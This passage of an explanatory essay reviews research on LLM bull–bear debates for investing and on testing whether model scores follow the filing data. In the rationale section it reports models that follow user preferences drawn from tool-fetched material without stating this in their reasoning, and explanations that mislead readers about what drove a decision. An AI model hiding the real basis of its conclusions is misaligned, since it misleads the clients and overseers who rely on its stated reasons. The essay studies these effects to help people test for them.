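The loss shows up in the accuracy of majority votes. If three independent voters are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The three models were right 60.1% of the time on average, so a majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, which is no better than the average for a single model.

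The figure of 1.03 probably overstates how alike the models are. It is based on only 177 cases in which all three issued a "buy" or "sell" and the outcome was known. Zhang excluded every "hold", so a "hold" never counted as disagreement. DeepSeek issued 205 "sell" calls over the whole period, but hardly any fell on days when the other two also issued a "buy" or "sell". The high correlation is also partly mechanical, because models that nearly always give the same answer are bound to be right or wrong together.

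The study is also limited because one person chose the stocks and ran the system, the data cover one market with a single sell-off, and the monthly outcomes of calls made a few days apart largely overlap. Zhang's results are a reason for caution about counting votes, but they do not test debate because the models had no opposing roles and never saw each other's answers.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) shows that discussion can strengthen a bias the models already have in common. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each built a share portfolio, then read the others' choices and revised their own over seven rounds. The copies began with a modest preference for American shares. At low temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, this preference grew into a heavily American consensus within one or two rounds, and returns worsened. The group was less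 prone to this at higher temperatures.

Okawa explains the pattern with an equation that physicists use for magnets. In its simplest form, opinions run from -1 to +1, and the group's average changes from round to round as follows:

next average = tanh((J × current average + h) ÷ T)

Here J is how strongly the agents conform, h is the lean each would have alone, and T is the randomness. Suppose T is 1 and h is 0.05. If J is 0.5, the group settles at a lean of about 0.10. If J is 1.5, agreement in each round strengthens agreement in the next, and the group settles at about 0.88. The shift from a small lean to a large one happens when J exceeds T, although it is gradual in small groups.

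Okawa found that a mix of different agents makes a runaway consensus less likely, which favours pairing a bull with a bear because their roles differ. But the portfolio builders were identical, so the experiment does not show whether different roles are enough when the underlying model is the same.

### How the judge chooses

Weighing arguments by their quality will improve a judge's investments only if better arguments accompany better investments. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) looked for this link. Their agents proposed portfolios, criticized each other's proposals and revised their own. A separate model scored the reasoning on its logic, use of evidence, attention to alternatives and causal claims.

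Over 210 runs, the correlation between this score and the portfolio's return was effectively zero (0.03). More demanding prompts raised the average reasoning score from 0.72 to 0.84 but did not reliably raise returns. A better-argued case for a share is apparently not much more likely to be right.

That conclusion needs some caution because the scores varied little across the 210 runs (standard deviation 0.02), which makes any link hard to detect. The scores were also averages over all the agents in a debate, so the experiment did not test whether the better-argued side of a disagreement tends to be correct.

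The order in which models answer can matter too. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong and two weaker models answered benchmark questions in turn, and a majority vote decided the group's answer. When the strong model answered last instead of first, it had less influence and the group was less accurate.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a weaker effect. The researchers tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Every agent's early statements on abortion, climate change and gun violence leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

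Neither experiment involved investments, and both measured the speakers' own final views. A facilitator that reads a finished transcript could be affected differently. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) gives one closer example, in which a judge and a critic discussed two answers and reached a different verdict after the answers swapped places. A bull–bear system can guard against this order effect by running each debate in both orders, which doubles the computation.

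Huang and colleagues also changed the judge. All six test runs finished with GPT-5-mini as the judge, but three of six failed with Gemini-2.5-flash because it put Johnson & Johnson in the portfolio, which was not among the permitted shares. Returns were similar in the runs that finished. This comparison does not isolate the judge's effect, because the researchers also changed the model behind all three debaters.

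A judge also cannot safely rely on how confident each side is. Prasad and Nguyen found that models in debates tend to become more confident as they argue, whichever side they are on.

### Taking the debate away

The most direct way to test whether a debate helps is to remove it and change nothing else. Huang and colleagues come closest to doing this in finance, although their agents specialized in areas such as company value, risk and price patterns instead of taking bullish and bearish sides. Each of their 35 historical scenarios combined a list of shares with a three-month period between 2021 and 2025.

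With simple prompts, averaging the portfolios of three specialists did no better than using a single agent (Sharpe ratios of 0.99 and 1.00). More structured prompts, which made the specialists give causal reasons and look for weak assumptions, raised the averaged portfolio's Sharpe ratio to 1.07. The researchers then added a round of criticism and revision, followed by a final judge. Compared with plain averaging, this made the portfolios less volatile, partly because they held more cash, but returns and Sharpe ratios tended to fall.

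A smaller comparison, which used still more detailed prompts for the debates, looks better for debate.

| Set-up | Scenarios | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 | 1.59% | 0.35 | 9.73% |
| Average of several agents, no debate | 3 | 2.43% | 0.58 | 8.61% |
| Debate, three agents | 3 | 2.46% | 0.76 | 5.33% |
| Debate, four agents over five rounds | 2 | -0.27% | -0.05 | 6.09% |

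The three-agent debate had the smallest drawdown, but its return was almost the same as the plain average's, and two or three scenarios are far too few to rank the methods. In the larger set of 210 runs, the debating agents beat splitting the money equally among the available shares only 33% of the time.

Longer debates made the agents agree more without improving their answers. In the five-round version, the agents began by proposing to hold between 10% and 50% of the portfolio in cash and ended between 55% and 61%. Most of this convergence came right after the first round of criticism. Huang and colleagues suggest that cautious arguments are easy to agree with and hard to fault, which would give a bear an advantage over a bull whatever the company's prospects.

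The researchers tried to keep the agents' views independent. Gentle reminders had no measurable effect, so the useful comparison is with a strict rule that let an agent change no more than 10% of its portfolio in a revision if its view was converging too quickly. This rule raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 in debates between two agents. With a third agent, the gain shrank to 0.04 and was not statistically significant, so the result may not be robust. If it holds up, the debate was useful because the agents held separate opinions, and much of the discussion was making those opinions more alike. AlphaAgents would be especially prone to this problem because it keeps its specialists talking until they agree.

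There is still no good evidence that a debate between a bull and a bear improves investment decisions. The published results for TradingAgents do not isolate the effect of its debate, AlphaAgents has no bull or bear agents, and the agents in the Stanford experiments by Huang and colleagues disagreed more about methods than about direction. A convincing test would keep the analysts' reports and the trader the same and replace only the bull and bear researchers and their facilitator.

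A debate that beats a single neutral answer may do so only because it uses more computation. TradingAgents, for example, makes 11 model calls for each prediction. A fairer comparison would use the same number of calls to produce separate neutral assessments and then average them.

Until someone runs that comparison, the optimist and the pessimist are better used to search the filing than to debate it. Each can look for what the other would miss, and a model with no role can then score everything they found.

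## How to test whether a conclusion follows from the data

A model with no assigned role can still miss evidence or rely on training data about a company, so its score needs testing too. Anyone with access to a model and a few filings can run the basic test, which compares the model's scores when only the role changes and when only the facts in the filing change.

The evidence score should stay the same in the first comparison, which tests invariance, and change in the second, which tests sensitivity. A model must pass both tests to show that it responds to the filing and not to the role, because a model that answers "hold" for every company passes the first perfectly, and one that reacts to everything in the prompt, including the role, can pass the second.

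### Running the two-way test

1. Choose a set of filings and write two versions of each, one strong and one weak, that differ in a single material fact. Decide beforehand which version deserves the higher score.
2. Write an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral prompt. Each should request the evidence score in the same words and the same format.
3. Run every combination of filing and role several times, always in a new conversation.
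4. Within each filing, subtract one score from another to find the effect of the role and the effect of the facts.

Here are invented results for one filing, leaving out the neutral prompt for now.

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap between roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong version | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weak version | 0.1 | -0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gap between versions | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Both roles score the strong version 0.5 higher than the weak one, so the evidence effect is 0.5. The combined role effect, from pessimist to optimist, is 0.4. The model's score therefore depends on the filing, but the role affects it almost as much as the facts do.

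Both roles correctly score the strong version higher than the weak one, but the optimist gives both versions higher scores than the pessimist does. The optimist scores the weak version above zero, while the pessimist scores it below. If the neutral prompt scored the two versions 0.5 and 0.0, the optimist would be adding 0.1 to each score and the pessimist subtracting 0.3.

The role effect is the same for both versions here, so subtracting a constant corrects it. Suppose instead that the optimist gave the weak version 0.5. The evidence effect would then be 0.1 for the optimist and still 0.5 for the pessimist, so the optimistic role would have made the model give less weight to bad news. Subtracting a constant would not correct this, and averaging over both roles would hide the difference between them.

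A tester can check the direction of the evidence effect, even though nobody can say exactly how large it should be. The tester can also write several versions of the same problem, from mild to severe, and check that the score falls as the problem gets worse.

### Changing one fact

Editing a filing is hard because one change requires others. If Calder Pumps' debt rises from $400 million to $600 million on the balance sheet, the interest expense, the cash flow statement and several notes must change too. Otherwise the model may lower its score because the accounts contradict each other, rather than because the debt rose.

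Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, avoided this problem by writing one self-contained risk disclosure for each of twelve American companies. A typical disclosure described a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They checked each disclosure against the whole filing and discarded any that would have required changes elsewhere in it.

They then compared the filing containing the disclosure with five versions in which a neutral paragraph of the same length replaced it. They needed several neutral versions because any new paragraph moves the score a little, whatever it contains. They also used ten more irrelevant paragraphs per company to measure how much the score usually moves when the added text is irrelevant.

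Removing a real fact takes similar care because filings repeat information. A tester who deletes a lawsuit from the notes must also delete any mention of it in the risk factors.

### Telling an effect from chance

Pairing means giving the same filing to both roles and subtracting one score from the other, as Asaad and colleagues did in their audit of role effects. This removes differences between companies from the comparison, which are usually much larger than the differences between roles.

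Suppose the optimist and the pessimist score the same 40 filings, and the optimist's scores are 0.4 higher on average. Scores vary between companies with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the gap between the two roles' scores for the same filing has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The 95% confidence interval, the range of average gaps reasonably compatible with the data, is about 0.37 to 0.43. If each role had read a different set of 40 filings, the interval would be wider, from about 0.27 to 0.53, despite using twice as many filings.

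Repeated runs help account for another source of error, the randomness in the model's answers. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) found that identical prompts could produce different scores for the same share. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 responses to every version of a prompt. In one case, 26 of the 30 responses from the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a piece of code did. After the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters, only 1 of 30 did.

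Running a model thirty times on one filing gives a good estimate for that filing but doesn't show whether the result holds for other companies. The tester should average the runs for each filing, then calculate the confidence interval across filings. One common method, the bootstrap, draws a new sample of filings from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average effect. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of those averages form the interval. Each draw must keep all the results for a filing together, because treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

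Even an interval that excludes zero may not be enough to support a conclusion. In one of Liu and Liu's tests, a risk disclosure raised a commercial model's estimate of the chance of default by 3.15 percentage points. The increase was significantly above zero but within the range that irrelevant paragraphs produced.

The requested output also has to stay the same across runs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that most models made more rational risky choices when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but that asking for a longer explanation often led to less rational choices than asking for one sentence. If only the pessimist were asked for an explanation, the test could not separate the effect of that request from the effect of the role.

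### Facts the model finds but does not use

Liu and Liu's experiment mainly tested whether a model that can locate a fact also uses it. They placed each company's material among increasing amounts of unrelated accounting and legal text, which gave no reason to judge the risk less serious.

The table shows how much the disclosure changed two judgments. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, chose between buying and selling, and Qwen3.8-Max, a commercial model, estimated the chance of default within a year.

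| Length of the text (tokens) | Rise in the probability of "sell" (Qwen3.5-9B) | Rise in the estimated chance of default (Qwen3.8-Max) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 8,000 | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 32,000 | 0.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 128,000 | 0.4 points | 3.2 points |

In separate conversations, Liu and Liu asked the models directly about the risk. Qwen3.5-9B found the disclosure for all twelve companies at every length, even where the disclosure had no detectable effect on the verdict. Qwen3.8-Max answered about as well at 128,000 tokens as at 2,000.

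The evidence is stronger for the smaller model. With only twelve companies, the decline for Qwen3.8-Max could be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-27B, a larger open-weight model, the disclosure's influence was still 3.4 points at full length, down from 10.5, so better models seem to postpone the problem.

Liu and Liu also tested how the 27B model's verdict changed when they removed real disclosures from 20 annual reports. When the model read a short excerpt, removing the disclosure changed the verdict by 3.7 points, although the interval narrowly included zero. When it read the complete report, the removal did not change the verdict, even though the model could find the disclosure in all 20 reports. The other facts about the company in a complete report might reasonably dilute the effect of one paragraph, so the experiment with unrelated text is the cleaner test.

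Longer documents weakened Qwen3.5-9B's response to the severity of a risk more than its ability to rank risks. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each risk, from harmless to nearly ruinous. As the text grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gap between the model's responses to the mildest and worst versions shrank from 23 points to 4. It still ranked pairs of risks correctly 79% of the time, compared with 93% in the short text.

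A model can pass the sensitivity test on an excerpt and fail it on the full filing, so the test should use documents as long as the ones the model will read in practice. The eight passages in the study by Asaad and colleagues came to about 3,200 tokens, so their results may not apply to a model that reads a whole annual report at once.

### Extracting the facts first

Liu and Liu restored the disclosure's influence by first asking the model what the filing said about the particular risk, then placing its answer just before the request for a verdict, with the filing still available. At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure's influence on Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.4 to 8.5 points, and the effect was in the expected direction for all twelve companies. Repeating the original paragraph in the same place had little effect.

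General summaries made the problem worse. When the model took notes on each part of the text and judged the company from those notes, the disclosure did not affect its judgment at any text length. The model had left the disclosure out of its notes in all 24 trials with the shortest text and in 21 of 24 with the longest. Many financial systems summarize long documents in a similar way, so checking the summary against a list of important facts is worthwhile.

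The successful method has two weaknesses. The question named the risk, but an analyst reading a new filing may not know which risk to ask about. Restating a fact can also give it too much weight. Even in the short text, where the model was already using the disclosure, extraction raised the disclosure's influence from 3.2 to 12.6 points, and we can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer to right.

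Extraction also helps with the role test, though Liu and Liu did not assign roles. A model with no role can list the facts, and the optimist and the pessimist can then judge the company from that same list. Any remaining gap between their conclusions comes from interpretation, as with the shared passages in the filings study. The method cannot reveal a fact that the list omits.

### Shuffling the order and masking the name

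A filing contains the same information whichever section comes first, so moving whole sections should not change the score. Liu and Liu found that order could reverse the effect of bad news in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B. A risk disclosure made the model 0.9 to 1.9 points more likely to say "sell" when unrelated text came after the company's material, but 3.0 to 5.1 points less likely when the same text came first. The reversal occurred at 8,000 tokens and above, and the researchers have no explanation for it.

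If a model gives the same score after parts of the filing are shuffled, this shows only that their order didn't affect the score. A model that ignored the filing would also give the same score. Shuffling individual sentences is a bad idea because many refer to the one before.

Masking a company's name tests whether the model's score depends on the company's reputation. If the score changes, the name probably mattered, though masking can also remove useful context. An unchanged score doesn't rule out reliance on reputation, because the model may still have recognized the company from the rest of the text.

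In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening remarks of earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. From one passage about production delays, a large order and a retail network, it correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. If a model can identify the company, masking has failed. Even if it can't, masking may not have worked, because the model may still draw on memories of the industry or the period.

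*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) recommends replacing the company's name in a filing with another company's, such as "Calder Pumps". If the analysis then includes facts about the original company that are not in the filing, the model is drawing on memory. The paper also suggests giving the model scrambled or irrelevant text. If the model responds with a detailed case for buying, it has not based that case on the text.

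### Why a persuasive rationale is weak proof

Reading the model's explanation is much easier than running any of these tests, and the explanation usually sounds sensible. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, who work for Spain's securities regulator, call this the "fluency trap". They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score Spanish shares and found basic mistakes in well-written answers. The models sometimes treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign instead of a possible bargain. One answer gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56.

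A careful reader can catch errors like these, but will find it harder to notice when an accurate rationale did not influence the verdict. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible reason is evidence that a model can write plausible reasons, and that separate evidence is needed to show what drove the decision.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how often models' written reasoning shows that an answer was tailored to the user. They gave 15 open-weight models questions along with clues about the user's preferences, such as political views. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in material that a software tool had supposedly fetched, such as emails or notes. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning included an explicit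 decision to follow it.

Every model stated this less often when the clue came from a tool, and also when it had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. None of the questions were financial, and the exact rates depended on which model judged the reasoning. But an investment assistant that reads a client's old emails is in a similar position, and its reasoning may not show that the emails influenced its conclusion.

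Rationales do carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether an employee would leave or whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

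gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%, so explanations helped for every model but left most wrong predictions uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 declined to steer a car away from a group of pedestrians, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did steer away when the researchers swapped the genders of the two groups.

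How far a model's written reasoning can be trusted probably depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer, and other research in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. A model may need written steps to calculate a growth rate but can recommend buying a stock without them, so its rationale for a recommendation is less trustworthy than its working for a calculation.

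### Testing the rationale

An explanation is more useful when the tester treats it as a prediction. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), if reversing a step in the reasoning leaves the answer the same, that step was irrelevant. For a filing, the tester can run a simple version of this check by changing the fact that the rationale cites and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues similarly count only the measured effects of edits as evidence, because they consider many of the explanations in their own study compelling but partly wrong.

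The same method works for facts that the rationale omits. Before reading the rationale, a person or a model with no assigned role lists the material facts in the filing. The tester notes which ones the rationale mentions, then removes each fact in turn and reruns the model.

| | Removing the fact changes the score | Removing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentions the fact | The fact mattered, as stated | The mention may be decoration |
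| Rationale omits the fact | The fact had an unstated influence | The model may have overlooked it |

Suppose the model's rationale for Calder's score praises the company's 12% growth and never mentions its debt. If deleting the debt from the filing raises the score, the model took the debt into account without mentioning it. If the score doesn't change, the model may have missed the largest risk in the filing. An unchanged score doesn't prove this, because two facts can support the same conclusion so well that removing either one makes no difference.

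People also often ask a model what would change its verdict. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices or heart disease, and then to alter the case to flip their own prediction. Without further instructions, the models usually succeeded by making huge changes. To make a house worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, which gives little information about where its threshold lay. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most suggestions failed. On the income questions, the success rate fell from 97% to 36%.

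In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ten open-weight models, mostly using film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When told to first identify their key reasons, models made neater edits that looked more like a person's, but these edits flipped the prediction less often.

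If a model's response is that it would have recommended Calder with $350 million of debt instead of $400 million, the tester should change the debt figure and ask again in a new conversation. The first response is useful as a suggestion for what to test.

### Changing the story and keeping the numbers

Companies put a slant on their results, so a model can pick up a bullish or bearish view from the document even when its prompt is neutral. Researchers can test for this with a counterfactual document, which keeps the same figures but rewrites the narrative around them.

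Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, applied this idea to executives' prepared remarks from a set of 35,203 earnings calls. A Llama 3 model rewrote the remarks to stress one of six qualities, such as confidence, optimism or uncertainty, with instructions to preserve the figures. A second copy of the model checked the rewrites, and Matera discarded any it did not clearly approve. Using the same model for both tasks is a weakness because the two copies may overlook the same mistakes.

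These documents went to a statistical model trained to predict human analysts' forecasts and companies' later earnings. Stressing uncertainty lowered the predicted forecasts by about 9 basis points (hundredths of a percent, here of the share price) and the predicted earnings by about 41. For a $100 share, that is 9 cents and 41 cents of earnings per share. Matera concludes that analysts give too little attention to talk of uncertainty and too much to optimism.

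These results concern predicting analysts' behaviour, so they don't show how a language model would judge the rewritten calls. The documents could still be used for a second two-way test. A tester would write a cheerful and a gloomy version of Calder's call, pair each with both strong and weak figures, and compare the effect of the tone with the effect of the numbers.

Tone may reasonably affect a model's conclusion. Matera found that the language of real calls helps to predict earnings, perhaps because executives know things that the accounts do not yet show. As in the framing experiments, the model cannot detect that the tester chose the wording. A rewrite that stresses risks may also introduce new ones, which would justify a lower score. Results are easier to interpret when a rewrite changes only how confident the speaker sounds.

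### Why backtests mislead

A backtest applies a method to past data to see how well it would have done. A good result may only reflect the model's memory, as with the earnings-call scores that improved before the training cutoff but not after it.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether American economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in past quarters, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters after October 2023, when its training data ended.

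That last figure is rough because the test period, which ended in February 2025, contains only about five quarters. But the same break appears in monthly data, where the model's average error for the unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points before the cutoff and 0.26 after it.

Researchers have proved that a backtest cannot separate skill from memory when the model has already seen the outcomes. A correct answer could come from either, and a wrong answer doesn't rule out memory, because a model told to forget the future may be imitating a less informed forecaster. Training the model to forget the outcomes doesn't solve this, because an outsider cannot tell whether it has lost the information or is withholding it.

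Knowledge of later events affects a model's other judgments as well as its forecasts. A model that has read about the financial crisis can't safely judge which risks in a 2007 earnings call were serious, and scoring the evidence in an old filing has the same problem. Extracting a reported revenue figure is usually safe, because later events don't change the right answer.

The role half of the two-way test works better on old filings than the evidence half does. Both roles draw on the same training data, so the effect of anything it revealed about the company's later history largely cancels when the tester subtracts their scores, provided that it affects both roles equally. In the evidence half, a model whose training data covered the company's later collapse may give a low score even after the tester deletes the warning sign. For their test on real disclosures, Liu and Liu therefore used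 filings published after the models' training data ended. They also deleted each disclosure and then asked about it, since a correct answer would have had to come from outside the document.

The cleanest test of forecasts is to record them before the outcomes exist. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk did this for ten months from April 2025, having language models score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index at the start of each month. They simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest. The models' portfolios beat the index by 0.35% a month with a simple question, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.24% a month with detailed instructions on what to calculate.

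Memory cannot explain those returns, but they cover only ten months in one market, and the models' developers updated them during that time. Tests on data from after the cutoff generally have small samples. If a model gets 12 of 20 forecasts right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of presenting a long backtest as the main result and a few recent months as confirmation.

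A long record of live forecasts would not replace the two-way test. If the market fell throughout the period, a model playing a short-seller could build an excellent record by giving every company a low score, whatever its filing contained.
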